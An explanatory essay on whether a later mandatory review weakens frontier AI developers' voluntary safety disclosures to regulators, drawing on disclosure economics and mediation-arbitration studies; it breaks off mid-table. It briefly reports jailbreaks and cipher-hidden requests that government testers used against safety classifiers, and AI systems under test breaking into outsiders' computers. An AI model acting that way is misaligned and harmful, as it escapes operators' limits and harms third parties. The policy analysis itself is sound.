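# Voluntary pre-deployment disclosure to AI regulators when a mandatory review follows

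## What is disclosed before release, to whom, and what "weakened" means

In voluntary pre-deployment disclosure, a company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) gives a public body safety information about a new model before releasing it, without being legally required to. Governments want this information because developers know far more about their models than officials do, a gap that *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) calls an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Developers have promised to narrow the gap by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the seventh of which covers sharing information with "trusted actors". According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), every frontier developer of the time had signed them.

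Voluntary disclosure is harder to judge when a public body with stronger powers will later review the same model and can order changes, delay its release or impose a fine. Developers who expect such a review might disclose either less or more beforehand.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, combines informal cooperation with binding powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. When the White House was considering a mandatory review in May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that it was unclear how the review would interact with those agreements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement, and the UK has not settled what would replace that arrangement.

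### What a developer can share

The most familiar disclosure is the result of a capability test, such as how well the model finds and exploits software flaws or how much it helps a novice with dangerous chemistry. A score is of limited use unless an official also knows how the developer designed the test and how hard its staff tried to draw out the capability.

Developers can also report ways around their safeguards, often called jailbreaks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The government testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide requests in ciphers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

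Incidents during training and testing became a prominent category of disclosure in 2026, after AI systems under test at several companies broke into outsiders' computers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document from the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law-firm commentary in National Law Review, explains that a firm first makes any reports the law requires, then volunteers the AI-specific details and the near-misses. Disclosure of near-misses depends most on goodwill, since outsiders may never learn about them otherwise.

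Disclosure can also cover the developer's own risk judgements, such as whether staff thought the safeguards were adequate, who objected and what management decided. Charnock and colleagues would add facts about how the company operates, such as the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews.

Finally, a developer can hand over the model itself. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions matter because when a model refuses a request, evaluators can't tell whether it could have fulfilled it.

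Who receives a disclosure depends on what it contains. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes sharing details of development and deployment only with governments, and information on risks and mitigations with governments, other developers and independent experts. For a developer, the more pressing question is whether the recipient can impose a penalty or only give advice.

### What an official can check

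A tester with access to the model can rerun a capability test or try a reported jailbreak, but cannot see how many other tests the developer ran and left out, or what the safety team said in a meeting. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders struggle to confirm a report without access to internal models and their surrounding infrastructure, and that a developer could understate its risks.

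Whether an official can verify a firm's account of an incident depends partly on legal powers. The US agencies' practices call on firms to retain evidence, including tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator could reconstruct what an agent did. An official who can compel a firm to produce those logs can check its account, while a voluntary tester has to accept the account or ask for the logs. Officials conducting a binding review can therefore verify things that they could not at the voluntary stage.

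Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls the widening gap between what AI systems can do and anyone's capacity to check them "verification asymmetry". Given CAISI's evaluations, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies chose. But government testers see what developers agree to show them, and some public programmes see less. New York's new state testing centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports.

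### Two stages and what passes between them

During the voluntary stage, a developer may share information or model access with a public body but cannot be legally compelled to. It may still feel considerable political or commercial pressure to take part. A binding review is a later examination by a body that can compel information, order changes, restrict release or impose penalties. A two-stage regime is one in which both apply to the same product or developer.

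Carry-over is the use, in the binding review, of information that the developer gave in the voluntary stage. In the simplest case, the reviewer reads the tester's file. Carry-over can also be indirect, since a tester who never shows the file may still mention which part of the model deserves a closer look. A use restriction can limit carry-over by restricting what a public body may do with information it received voluntarily, and staff separation can limit it by keeping the people who received that information out of the binding decision.

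Carry-over can also happen by accident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority. In its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warns governments against designing information sharing in a way that inadvertently triggers incident-reporting duties.

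A developer may not know how far its information will travel. NIST states that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's testing. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) described officials of the centre (by then renamed CAISSI) as reporting informally to a White House office. Neither fact shows that anyone has used voluntary information against a developer, but a cautious company lawyer might ask about both.

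### Five forms of withholding

Suppose a developer called Tarn plans to release a model in eight weeks. One of its testers finds that the model's safeguards against helping with toxic chemicals fail in 12 of 100 attempts when a user splits a request into harmless-looking parts. Tarn has no duty to tell anyone yet.

A developer can stay out of voluntary testing by refusing government testers altogether or by withholding a particular model from them. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that every major US frontier developer was participating in CAISI's testing, so outright refusal was not the problem in the US at that time. Withholding a particular model is easier to overlook. Charnock and colleagues note that models companies use internally face limited external oversight, even when those models help build the next ones.

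Tarn can report late. Executive Order 14409 asks participating developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). A result that Tarn hands over on the last day is hardly more useful than one it withholds. Some delays aren't evasive, though. Tarn may need time to check whether its 12 failures are a scoring error, and the Forum's slides also caution against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

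A developer can report only the tests that went well. Published commitments often leave room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promise that it "may" engage governments and will "aim to" share relevant information, and finds the language fairly vague. The promise to share information also applies only if the company itself judges that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

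It can word the finding favourably. "Safeguards held in the large majority of attempts" is true of Tarn's model but omits the technique an official would need to repeat the test.

Tarn can also decline to find out more. If it cancels the obvious next experiment, which would test whether a patient user gets through every time, it has no result to report. This stretches the word "withholding", since Tarn keeps back nothing it knows, but the official ends up equally ignorant. Telling staff not to write a finding down has much the same effect. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that pressure for *public* disclosure could discourage developers from looking too closely at their own governance. Applying this to disclosure to regulators is an inference, though the prospect of a fine seems at least as good a reason not to look.

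Some ordinary legal advice comes close to these forms without being improper. The National Law Review commentary recommends that firms, where appropriate, have counsel direct incident investigations to preserve legal privilege. A reviewer may then be unable to obtain the findings.

An official can see that a company isn't taking part in voluntary disclosure, but a test that nobody ran leaves almost no trace. A steady flow of reports is therefore weak evidence that developers are being candid.

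### Weakened compared with what

A claim that a later review weakens disclosure needs a comparison, and the right one depends on what the government has to decide.

A government that already has voluntary testing and is considering a binding review should compare the two-stage regime with the voluntary stage alone, looking at what developers volunteer under each. A government that is already committed to a binding review and is deciding whether to put a voluntary stage before it should compare the two-stage regime with the binding review alone, looking at everything public bodies learn by either route and how early they learn it. A government that has both stages and is drafting the rules between them should compare full carry-over with limited carry-over.

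These comparisons can give opposite answers on the same facts. In an invented example, developers hold ten adverse findings, and a reviewer working alone discovers half of those it has not been told about. Developers volunteer six findings when no review follows, four when a review follows with full carry-over, and six when a review follows but the rules stop the reviewer from using the volunteered findings.

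| Arrangement | Findings volunteered | Findings known to any public body in the end | Findings the reviewer can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary stage only | 6 | 6 | no reviewer |
| Binding review only | none | 5 | 5 |
| Two stages, full carry-over | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Two stages, limited carry-over | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Adding the review cuts voluntary disclosure from six findings to four, so someone concerned with the testing programme will say that the review weakened it. But public bodies learn of seven findings under the two-stage regime and only five under a binding review alone. Limits on carry-over restore the two lost disclosures, but the reviewer can then act on five findings instead of seven, because it must discover each one itself. The table also leaves out timing, although a finding is more useful eight weeks before release than in a review after release.

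The fall from six to four is an assumption, and it is the one in dispute.

### Candour or silence: which becomes costly

One hypothesis is that a later review discourages candour. If Tarn reports its 12 failures, the reviewer already knows the technique, can order a repair before release, and can establish when Tarn knew. If Tarn had kept quiet, the reviewer might never have thought to split a request in that way. Charnock and colleagues concede that sharing findings privately with regulators limits public embarrassment but cannot stop the regulators from judging a company's practices inadequate. In a parallel case from cybersecurity, *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain* summarises an inspector general's report in which concern about "regulatory consequences" was among the things that had affected private firms' sharing, along with competitive and legal worries.

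The rival hypothesis is that the review makes silence risky. With no review to come, Tarn could keep its result to itself and probably hear no more about it. In a review, officials could demand the test logs and find the 12 failures, and Tarn would have to answer for both the flaw and its silence. Reporting early gives Tarn eight weeks to fix the problem before the review. Charnock and colleagues make a version of this argument too, writing that developers who spot worrying uses of a model early can deal with them before they grow into serious incidents or enforcement actions.

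They also think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published safety frameworks create a written record that regulators can later hold them to. Such a record helps to expose false statements, but it does little about an experiment that Tarn cancelled. A developer that fears the record also has a reason to put less in it.

So far both hypotheses are arguments about incentives. The roughly 40 CAISI evaluations show that developers will share a good deal with a tester that needs their consent for access, but they don't show what developers would share if the tester were backed by a body that could impose penalties.

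The two could also both be right about the same company. A reviewer with access to Tarn's model has a fair chance of finding the jailbreak, so Tarn takes a risk if it doesn't disclose it. The same reviewer may never hear of a meeting at which two of Tarn's engineers called the safeguards inadequate, so Tarn has little to gain by disclosing that. A later review might then lead companies to share more test results but fewer of the frank internal judgements that officials are least likely to obtain any other way.

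## Working out whether a developer gains by disclosing early

Whether a developer facing a later review loses more by disclosing early or by staying silent depends on a few quantities, and an invented example shows how they can favour opposite choices. Tarn, the imaginary developer whose chemical safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts, now has two problems in its unreleased model. Each costs 10 to fix, in any unit of money, since only the relative sizes matter.

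Problem A is the safeguard failure. Tarn's engineers already have a good idea of how to fix it, so early advice from the regulator is worth only 5 to them. Problem B is a test result suggesting that the model has learned dangerous information about toxic chemicals. Government chemists can interpret that result much better than Tarn can, so their advice is worth 15.

### With no review to follow

Suppose Tarn fixes every problem it reports and no others. If no review follows, Tarn loses nothing by staying silent. If it discloses A, it pays 10 for the repair and gets advice worth 5, a net cost of 5, so it withholds A. Disclosing B brings a net gain of 5, so Tarn discloses B.

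In a purely voluntary programme, developers therefore disclose the problems that officials can help with. The jailbreak findings that government testers gave Anthropic and OpenAI fit this pattern.

### With a binding review to follow

The next case adds a binding review with full carry-over. A reviewer who learns of a problem holds up the release, even if Tarn has already made the repair, and the delay costs Tarn 40. If Tarn reports nothing, the reviewer finds the problem with detection probability q.

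Disclosing A now costs 45 (10 for the repair plus 40 for the delay, less 5 for the advice), and disclosing B costs 35. If Tarn stays silent, it pays 50 if the reviewer finds the problem and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 50q. Tarn therefore discloses A only if q exceeds 0.9, and B only if q exceeds 0.7.

If Tarn stays silent, it has a chance of 1 − q of avoiding a bill of 50, so it discloses only if the advice is worth more than 50 × (1 − q). When q is 0.8, that chance is worth 10, which is more than the advice on A but less than the advice on B.

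| Detection probability | Expected cost of silence | Problem A | Problem B | Effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | withhold | disclose | |
| 0.1 | 5 | withhold | withhold | loses B |
| 0.8 | 40 | withhold | disclose | none |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | disclose | disclose | gains A |

The weak review does the damage here. It adds 40 to the cost of candour and only 5 to the cost of silence.

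The gain from the strong review is also smaller than it looks, because the reviewer would have found A anyway 95% of the time. Tarn's report mostly brings the finding forward, although several weeks' notice before a release may still be worth a lot. The loss from the weak review is almost total, because the reviewer will find only 10% of the B-type problems that Tarn would otherwise have volunteered.

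Making the review harsher doesn't help. If the delay costs 90 instead of 40, disclosing B costs Tarn 85, while staying silent costs 80 at a detection probability of 0.8, so Tarn stops reporting B. A developer that discloses always bears the delay, while a silent one bears it only if the reviewer finds the problem. A penalty for concealment, by contrast, would fall only on developers that stay silent.

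Tarn can also wait and report the problem when the binding review opens. That costs 50, since Tarn pays for the repair and the delay and gets no early advice. Early disclosure costs less by the value of that advice, which is 5 for A and 15 for B. Late reporting is also never better than silence, which costs at most 50. Late reporting becomes relevant when the reviewer can compel a complete answer, because Tarn must then disclose eventually. In that case, Tarn does best to report both problems early. This is the most favourable case for a two-stage regime, and it requires a reviewer who can tell a complete answer from an incomplete one.

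### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the reviewer delays the release even when Tarn has already repaired the problem. A reviewer might do so to check the repair, or because one flaw suggests others. If the reviewer did not delay the release over repaired problems, disclosing A would cost 5, as it did with no review, and Tarn would report A whenever q exceeded 0.1 and B at any value of q. Before considering how well the reviewer detects flaws, anyone designing a two-stage regime should probably decide how the reviewer will treat flaws that the developer has reported and fixed.

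The example also leaves out harm after release and the resulting lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose that an unrepaired problem the reviewer misses later costs Tarn an expected 20. Tarn would then repair both problems even if it told nobody. With no review to follow, it would also disclose both, because the advice makes the repairs cheaper. A review with a detection probability of 0.8, which had no effect before, now discourages Tarn from disclosing A. Repairing A quietly has an expected cost of 42 (10 for the repair, plus a 0.8 chance of the delay), against 45 for disclosing it, so Tarn repairs A without disclosing it. Liability therefore ensures that Tarn repairs the problem, but not reliably that it discloses it. In this version, no review, however strong, can add a disclosure, because Tarn would disclose both problems without one.

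Tarn has to guess q, which is hard when the reviewing body is new. Its value also varies with the kind of finding, since a reviewer can discover a jailbreak much more easily than a frank internal judgement.

The two problems are also not independent. If a report on B leads the reviewer to examine the part of the model where A is, and this raises the chance of finding A from 0.5 to 0.7, Tarn's expected loss from staying silent about A rises by 10. Tarn will count that 10 against disclosing B.

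Finally, the example leaves out the reviewer's suspicion. q stays the same whether Tarn reports a dozen problems or none, although an experienced official would wonder about a developer that reported none.

### Why silence should look like bad news

Two papers from 1981 analyze disclosure to a suspicious recipient. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Knowing this, every seller states the true number.

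Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for persuasion games, in which an informed party with a stake in the decision chooses what evidence to show the decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. He shows that the informed party discloses everything relevant in every sequential equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium roughly means that the decision-maker responds sensibly to any report and can't commit in advance to ignoring it.

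In Tarn's case, a reviewer who hears nothing would assume the worst problem Tarn could be hiding and delay the release accordingly. Tarn would then lose at least 50 by staying silent, however poor the reviewer is at finding problems, but only 45 or 35 by disclosing.

The conclusion needs strong assumptions. Statements must be true, free to make and easy to check, and the recipient must know that the sender has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect check the claim "I have reported everything I know." Officials testing an AI model can't check that claim from a developer, so the assumption fits their situation badly.

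The recipient must also be able to act on the suspicion that a developer's silence raises. A reviewer whose decisions are binding can penalize silence, whereas a voluntary tester with no say over the release can't. But a reviewer that has to give reasons for its decisions may find it hard to justify a delay just because the developer volunteered nothing.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results. Suppose a developer has run 200 tests and an official has time for 20. In the equilibrium he describes, the developer reports the 20 most favourable, and the official should assume that the other 180 came out no better than the worst of the 20. The official isn't exactly fooled but learns much less than the developer knows.

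Disclosing more may not solve this. Grossman warns that if the duty to disclose is very broad, sellers who fear later lawsuits will disclose so much, some of it irrelevant, that the disclosures become too noisy to reveal quality. An AI developer has a similar reason to send everything if it expects a hostile reviewer to search its early reports for omissions.

### When silence is safe

Unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, describes his 1983 model, in which a manager wants to raise the firm's current market value but must bear a cost to disclose, most plausibly because competitors learn from the disclosure. The manager reveals news above some threshold and withholds the rest, even though investors know that withheld news tends to be worse.

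For example, suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a developer benefits by one unit for each point an official credits it with, and that disclosing takes away 10 units. Developers scoring below 20 stay silent, and the official correctly credits each of them with 10, the group's average. A developer scoring exactly 20 would gain 10 units of credit by disclosing but lose 10 units in the process, so it has no reason to disclose.

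Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes that in Verrecchia's work the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosure and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. If the same holds for AI, a developer should find it harder to withhold a measured failure rate than an engineer's unease.

Only a developer that discloses takes on the staff time, legal fees and risk of a leak. The delay of 40 in Tarn's example is different, because a suspicious reviewer would impose it on a silent developer too. The burdens of disclosing are real for AI companies, particularly when the report describes a working jailbreak, but they are probably small compared with the losses from a delayed release.

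Doubt about what the developer knows is a more serious obstacle. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. One answer, in Verrecchia's summary of this line of work, is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information. A firm with bad news can then stay silent and look like a firm with no news.

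Suppose that disclosure is free, safety scores are on the same scale as before, and an official thinks it equally likely that a developer has or hasn't run the test. Developers with scores below about 41 will then keep quiet. If the official is 90 per cent sure that the developer ran the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. For tests that are sometimes inconclusive, *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* similarly finds that a seller with a bad result says nothing and that the buyer may take this silence at face value.

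This exception to unravelling fits AI developers better than the others, because developers choose their own tests and some of the results are ambiguous. It also suggests that a public body could reduce withholding by learning which tests a developer has run, even without seeing the results.

A competitor's report can have the same effect. Dye and Sridharan's *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (1995) describes how other banks announced their own figures after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. The banks were trying to influence investors, but an AI regulator that receives one company's report on a new kind of failure can at least ask the others whether they have looked for it.

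Verrecchia points out that a firm may delay disclosing news that must eventually emerge if the news becomes less competitively sensitive over time. A developer might delay a report on a safeguard for that reason, without intending to evade the reviewer. Managers also have a reason to disclose early, because prompt reporting shows competence, a point Verrecchia credits to Trueman (1986).

A later mandatory review can encourage voluntary disclosure even if it catches no one. Verrecchia cites Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) for the possibility that requiring more disclosure gives firms more reason to volunteer information. He also cites Gigler and Hemmer (1999), who suggest that mandatory reports let managers make credible voluntary statements, because the later report will confirm or contradict them. A developer with good news would therefore welcome a reviewer who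 could confirm it, especially when an official can't check the claim at the time, as with Tarn's assurance that a repair will be ready before release.

Whether better outside information draws out more disclosure seems to depend on whether disclosure or concealment is costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study several informed parties trying to influence one recipient. When disclosure is costly, under some conditions, one party's disclosures reduce the others', and better outside information can leave the recipient worse off. When concealment is costly, each party's disclosures encourage the others to reveal more. A binding review differs somewhat from an outside source in their model because it also imposes the delay. Still, the result agrees with Tarn's arithmetic that a better-informed reviewer may get less information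 from developers if only those who disclose bear the costs.

### The ratchet effect

Whether a developer gains by disclosing early also depends on its later dealings with the regulator, because it will return with more models. Repeated dealings can support honesty. Verrecchia reports that Stocken (2000) found concern for reputation could be enough to make a manager reveal everything, even where nobody could verify the statements. But repeated dealings also give the regulator a chance to use what it has learned.

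Suppose Tarn shows that a new safeguard holds in 99 of 100 attempts, when the reviewer would have accepted 95. The result gets Tarn a faster review, worth 8. If the reviewer then requires 99 from Tarn's next two models, and meeting that standard costs an extra 6 each time, Tarn gains 8 but loses 12, so it would have done better to show 95.

This is the ratchet effect, in which good performance now leads to a stricter target later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, model it with a planner and a firm that knows its own productivity. The planner sets a new incentive scheme each period based on the firm's results and can't commit in advance to keeping the terms unchanged. A productive firm therefore has an incentive to underproduce early on, so that the planner thinks it is less productive.

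In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) study a regulator who sees a firm's performance but can't separate ability from effort. They find that when ability varies continuously across firms, no first-period scheme can induce every firm to reveal its ability. Firms of differing ability end up performing alike, so the regulator can't tell them apart.

The assumption that regulators cannot commit to future standards fits AI regulation fairly well. Models change quickly, so a regulator would be unwise to promise to freeze its standards for several years. Other parts of the theory fit less well. The firms in the theory respond to payments from the planner or regulator, whereas an AI developer mainly wants permission to release its model. A regulator may also apply a tighter standard to every developer, and the company that revealed what was possible might welcome this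 if its rivals struggle to comply.

The ratchet effect predicts that firms will withhold good news. It gives Tarn a reason to hide that the repair took two days, or that a cheap monitoring tool catches most misuse, but no reason to hide the 12 failures. Unravelling predicts that firms will hurry to disclose such facts. A regulator who looks only for concealed failures would miss good news that a firm has withheld.

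### Testing under a duty to disclose

A developer can also avoid disclosing a bad test result by not running the test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, consider a seller that can choose whether to test its product, while buyers can't see whether it has. With no duty to disclose, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and reports. If the seller must disclose any test result, buyers take silence to mean that it ran no test, so it can leave the product untested without being suspected of hiding a bad result.

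In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) assumes that the cost of acquiring information varies between parties, so outsiders can't tell who has acquired it. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers gather more information than is socially worthwhile because they can withhold bad results. A duty to disclose reduces this effort, which is not always a loss in the model, and Shavell generally favours such a duty for sellers.

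Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the same logic to dangerous products. Mandatory disclosure is better for any given amount of information that firms hold, because consumers can use that information. But firms learn more about their products' risks when they can stay silent about bad results, and this can make voluntary disclosure better overall. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, because the firm then gains nothing by hiding a risk. For AI, this would require the developer to be able to pay for all the harm, which is doubtful for the catastrophic risks that concern regulators most.

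None of these models has two stages, but they still apply to a two-stage regime. Tarn has no duty to disclose anything at the voluntary stage, but if the binding reviewer can later demand every test record, Tarn has to assume that it may have to hand over the record of any test it runs now.

Suppose the experiment that Tarn considered cancelling costs 2, a clean result is worth 10 in faster clearance, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it turns up a flaw like A. If Tarn may keep a bad result to itself, it always expects to gain at least 5 from running the experiment, because it benefits from a clean result and can treat a bad one as though it had never looked. If Tarn must report whatever it finds, a flaw costs it 45, and the experiment has an expected net cost of 8.5. If Tarn doesn't run the experiment, a flaw costs it 50 if the reviewer finds it. The expected cost of not looking is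 therefore 15q, where q is the chance that the reviewer finds the flaw if it exists. Tarn runs the experiment only if q is above about 0.57.

The tendency is weaker for real developers than for the sellers in these models. A developer needs to know what its model can do in order to build and sell it, so it will run many tests whatever the disclosure rules are. The tests it is most likely to skip are those with little commercial use, such as a long search for ways to get the model to help with toxic chemicals. Regulators could require those tests, but a developer that doesn't want to find a flaw can comply without trying very hard.

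## Evidence from bargaining: mediation followed by arbitration

People in a legal dispute face a choice much like Tarn's when they agree to try mediation before arbitration, a combination lawyers call med-arb. A mediator helps them look for a settlement but can't impose one. If they don't settle, an arbitrator, who acts as a private judge, hears the case and issues a binding award. The mediation resembles the voluntary stage and the arbitration the binding review, since what a party admits to the mediator might count against it later.

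In the same-person version, the mediator becomes the arbitrator if the talks fail. This saves money because a second person doesn't have to learn the case. In the two-person version, the arbitrator is someone who did not attend the mediation. Some parties reverse the order and use arb-med, in which the arbitrator hears the case first and seals the award in an envelope. The parties then try mediation and open the envelope only if they can't agree.

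Lu (2022), in *Med-Arb and Arb-Med*, explains why lawyers worry when the same person mediates and then arbitrates. Mediators often meet each party alone and encourage it to speak frankly, so a mediator who later arbitrates may have heard claims that the other side had no chance to answer. The arbitrator may be unable to disregard those claims even when trying to. Lu cites psychological research in which even judges failed to disregard information they were supposed to ignore.

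### Hiding weaknesses, or behaving better

Suppose a supplier's own engineers doubt that a part met its specification. If the supplier admits this to a mediator with no further role, it might settle cheaply by replacing the part, but if the mediator may later decide the case, the admission could make the supplier lose. Stipanowich (2021), in *Arbitration, Mediation, and Mixed Modes*, warns that parties facing this risk may disclose less and try to "spin" the mediator. He quotes a lawyer who sat through thirteen mediation sessions with a neutral who would afterwards make findings of fact for the court. The lawyer said both sides ended up "putting on a performance of sorts" for the neutral.

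Stipanowich also describes a subcontractor that confided in a mediator, took his comments as support and readily agreed to let him arbitrate. He ruled for the other side, partly because of information the subcontractor had given him in private, which had not come up at the hearing. The subcontractor had already counted the expected award as an asset in a merger, and it eventually went bankrupt. Part of its mistake was reading too much into friendly remarks, and a developer could do the same with early advice from officials.

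But a party also has good reason to cooperate with a mediator who may soon decide its case. Stonewalling or making absurd demands in front of the mediator is risky, and both sides may settle to avoid an imposed decision. A party can therefore become more reasonable and less frank at the same time.

Practitioners disagree about how much withholding occurs. Lu reports that some consider it rare. In a 2014 survey that Stipanowich cites, 50 of 74 experienced mediators who had served as both mediator and arbitrator called the experience generally satisfactory, although several of the dissatisfied mediators mentioned a loss of candour. Both reports are weak evidence, because mediators don't know when a party has misled them.

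### Experiments on behaviour and settlement

McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, studied real disputes at a community mediation centre. They randomly assigned disputants and third parties to three procedures. If the disputants failed to agree, the hearing ended under the first procedure, the mediator arbitrated under the second, and a different person arbitrated under the third.

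Disputants who knew that the mediator might arbitrate did more problem solving, and were less hostile and competitive, than those in mediation alone. Disputants who expected someone new to arbitrate fell between these two groups. The experiment probably had only about a dozen cases per procedure. Pruitt (1995), in *Process and Outcome in Community Mediation*, describes 36 cases from the Buffalo City Court that researchers randomly assigned to different mediation conditions, and these are likely the 1987 cases.

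The main results concern how disputants behaved, not how much they disclosed. Problem solving usually requires some exchange of information, so the findings count somewhat against the idea that people withhold information from someone who will later judge their case. But disputants who behaved constructively could still have withheld the fact most damaging to them.

The mediators may also have caused some of the difference. According to Bowles (2005), studies show that mediators who can impose a solution intervene more forcefully and sometimes use heavy-handed tactics to get an agreement. McGillicuddy and colleagues found that mediators who would hand the case to a separate arbitrator were less involved throughout the session than those in the other two procedures. If officials behaved similarly, separating testers from reviewers might make the testers less useful.

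*Putting the Cart Before the Horse* (Conlon, Moon and Ng, 2002) compared med-arb with arb-med in disputes between individuals, between teams, and between an individual and a team. Under arb-med, where the award is sealed before mediation begins, parties settled more often in mediation and reached settlements of higher joint benefit. The reported outcomes are again settlements and their value, not disclosure. The higher joint benefit may still indicate more disclosure, because parties often have to reveal what they care about to find a trade that suits both.

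Sealing the award before mediation removes carry-over, because nothing a party tells the mediator can change the award. Lu points out that arbitrating first also means that, by the time the parties mediate, they have learned about the strength of their cases from the arbitration and have already paid for it.

The cost of arbitration should make settlement less likely under arb-med. In Lu's model, two risk-averse parties dispute $100. If arbitration is free and each party thinks it has an even chance of winning, each prefers a certain $25 or more to the gamble, so both would accept any split from 25–75 to 75–25. If each still has to pay a cost of one unit on Lu's scale, the range widens to between 16–84 and 84–16. Under arb-med, the parties can no longer avoid that cost by settling, so the range doesn't widen. Cost therefore can't explain why parties settled more often under arb-med in the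 experiment. Freedom to speak might explain it, but so might uncertainty about the envelope or what the parties learned in the arbitration.

### When arbitration discourages bargaining

The prospect of arbitration can also hinder negotiations in which nobody has anything to hide. If both sides expect the arbitrator to split the difference, each concession moves the midpoint against the side that makes it, so both hold back concessions. Labour economists call this the chilling effect. Tarn might similarly refuse to adopt an extra safeguard at the voluntary stage if it expects the reviewer to treat that safeguard as the starting point for further demands.

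Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer, should make holding out riskier. Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, compared it in the laboratory with conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator may choose any award. Final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Disputes were less common when they cost the bargainers more money. In the working paper of the same title, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) also found that disputes were less common when awards under conventional arbitration varied more, which suggests that the bargainers disliked risk.

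These results are about dispute rates, not disclosure. Many arbitration experiments give both bargainers the same information, so neither has anything private to disclose. The results support the idea that people negotiate less seriously when the alternative is cheap and predictable, but they can't show whether people become less honest.

*Alternative dispute resolution*, David Dickinson's review for IZA World of Labor, reports that disputes in the Canadian public sector were more common under compulsory arbitration than where workers had a right to strike. It also describes laboratory evidence for a "narcotic effect", in which bargainers who have used arbitration become more likely to use it again.

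Dickinson is more optimistic about a non-binding stage before arbitration. In laboratory studies, a third party's non-binding recommendation reduced disputes, even when the arbitrator later ignored it. He argues that this happens because bargainers tend to be overconfident about the award, and the recommendation makes their expectations more realistic. Early advice from officials could similarly correct the expectations of a developer that has put off an expensive repair because it wrongly expects a lenient review.

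When the recommendation could influence the award, disputes were least common if the arbitrator mostly ignored it or mostly adopted it. They were more common when the arbitrator gave it intermediate weight, perhaps because the bargainers were unsure what to expect. The recommendation was a third party's opinion rather than a party's admission, so the result is only indirect evidence about what happens when a party's own disclosures carry over to a later stage. Still, it suggests that a vague promise to give early information "some weight" could be worse than a clear rule either way.

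### What people admit to a mediator

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, measured candour directly. They recruited 144 people, mostly students, and had pairs of them divide 100 points. Each player was either strong or weak, and only that player knew which. If a pair failed to agree, the 100 points shrank to 70. Two players of equal strength then got 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one took all 70. This gave weak players a reason to hide their weakness.

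In one version of the game, players told each other, truthfully or not, whether they were strong or weak, and then made their demands. In another, they sent the message privately to a computer mediator, which followed a published rule. The computer either recommended a split or did not mediate, and both players were free to reject a recommended split. In a third version, another participant acted as mediator, with no fixed rule. Players could also stay silent, but few did.

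| Weak players sent their message to | Admitted weakness when half of players were strong | Admitted weakness when a third of players were strong |
|---|---|---|
| The other player | 31% | 30% |
| A human mediator | 38% | 49% |
| The computer mediator | 57% | 64% |

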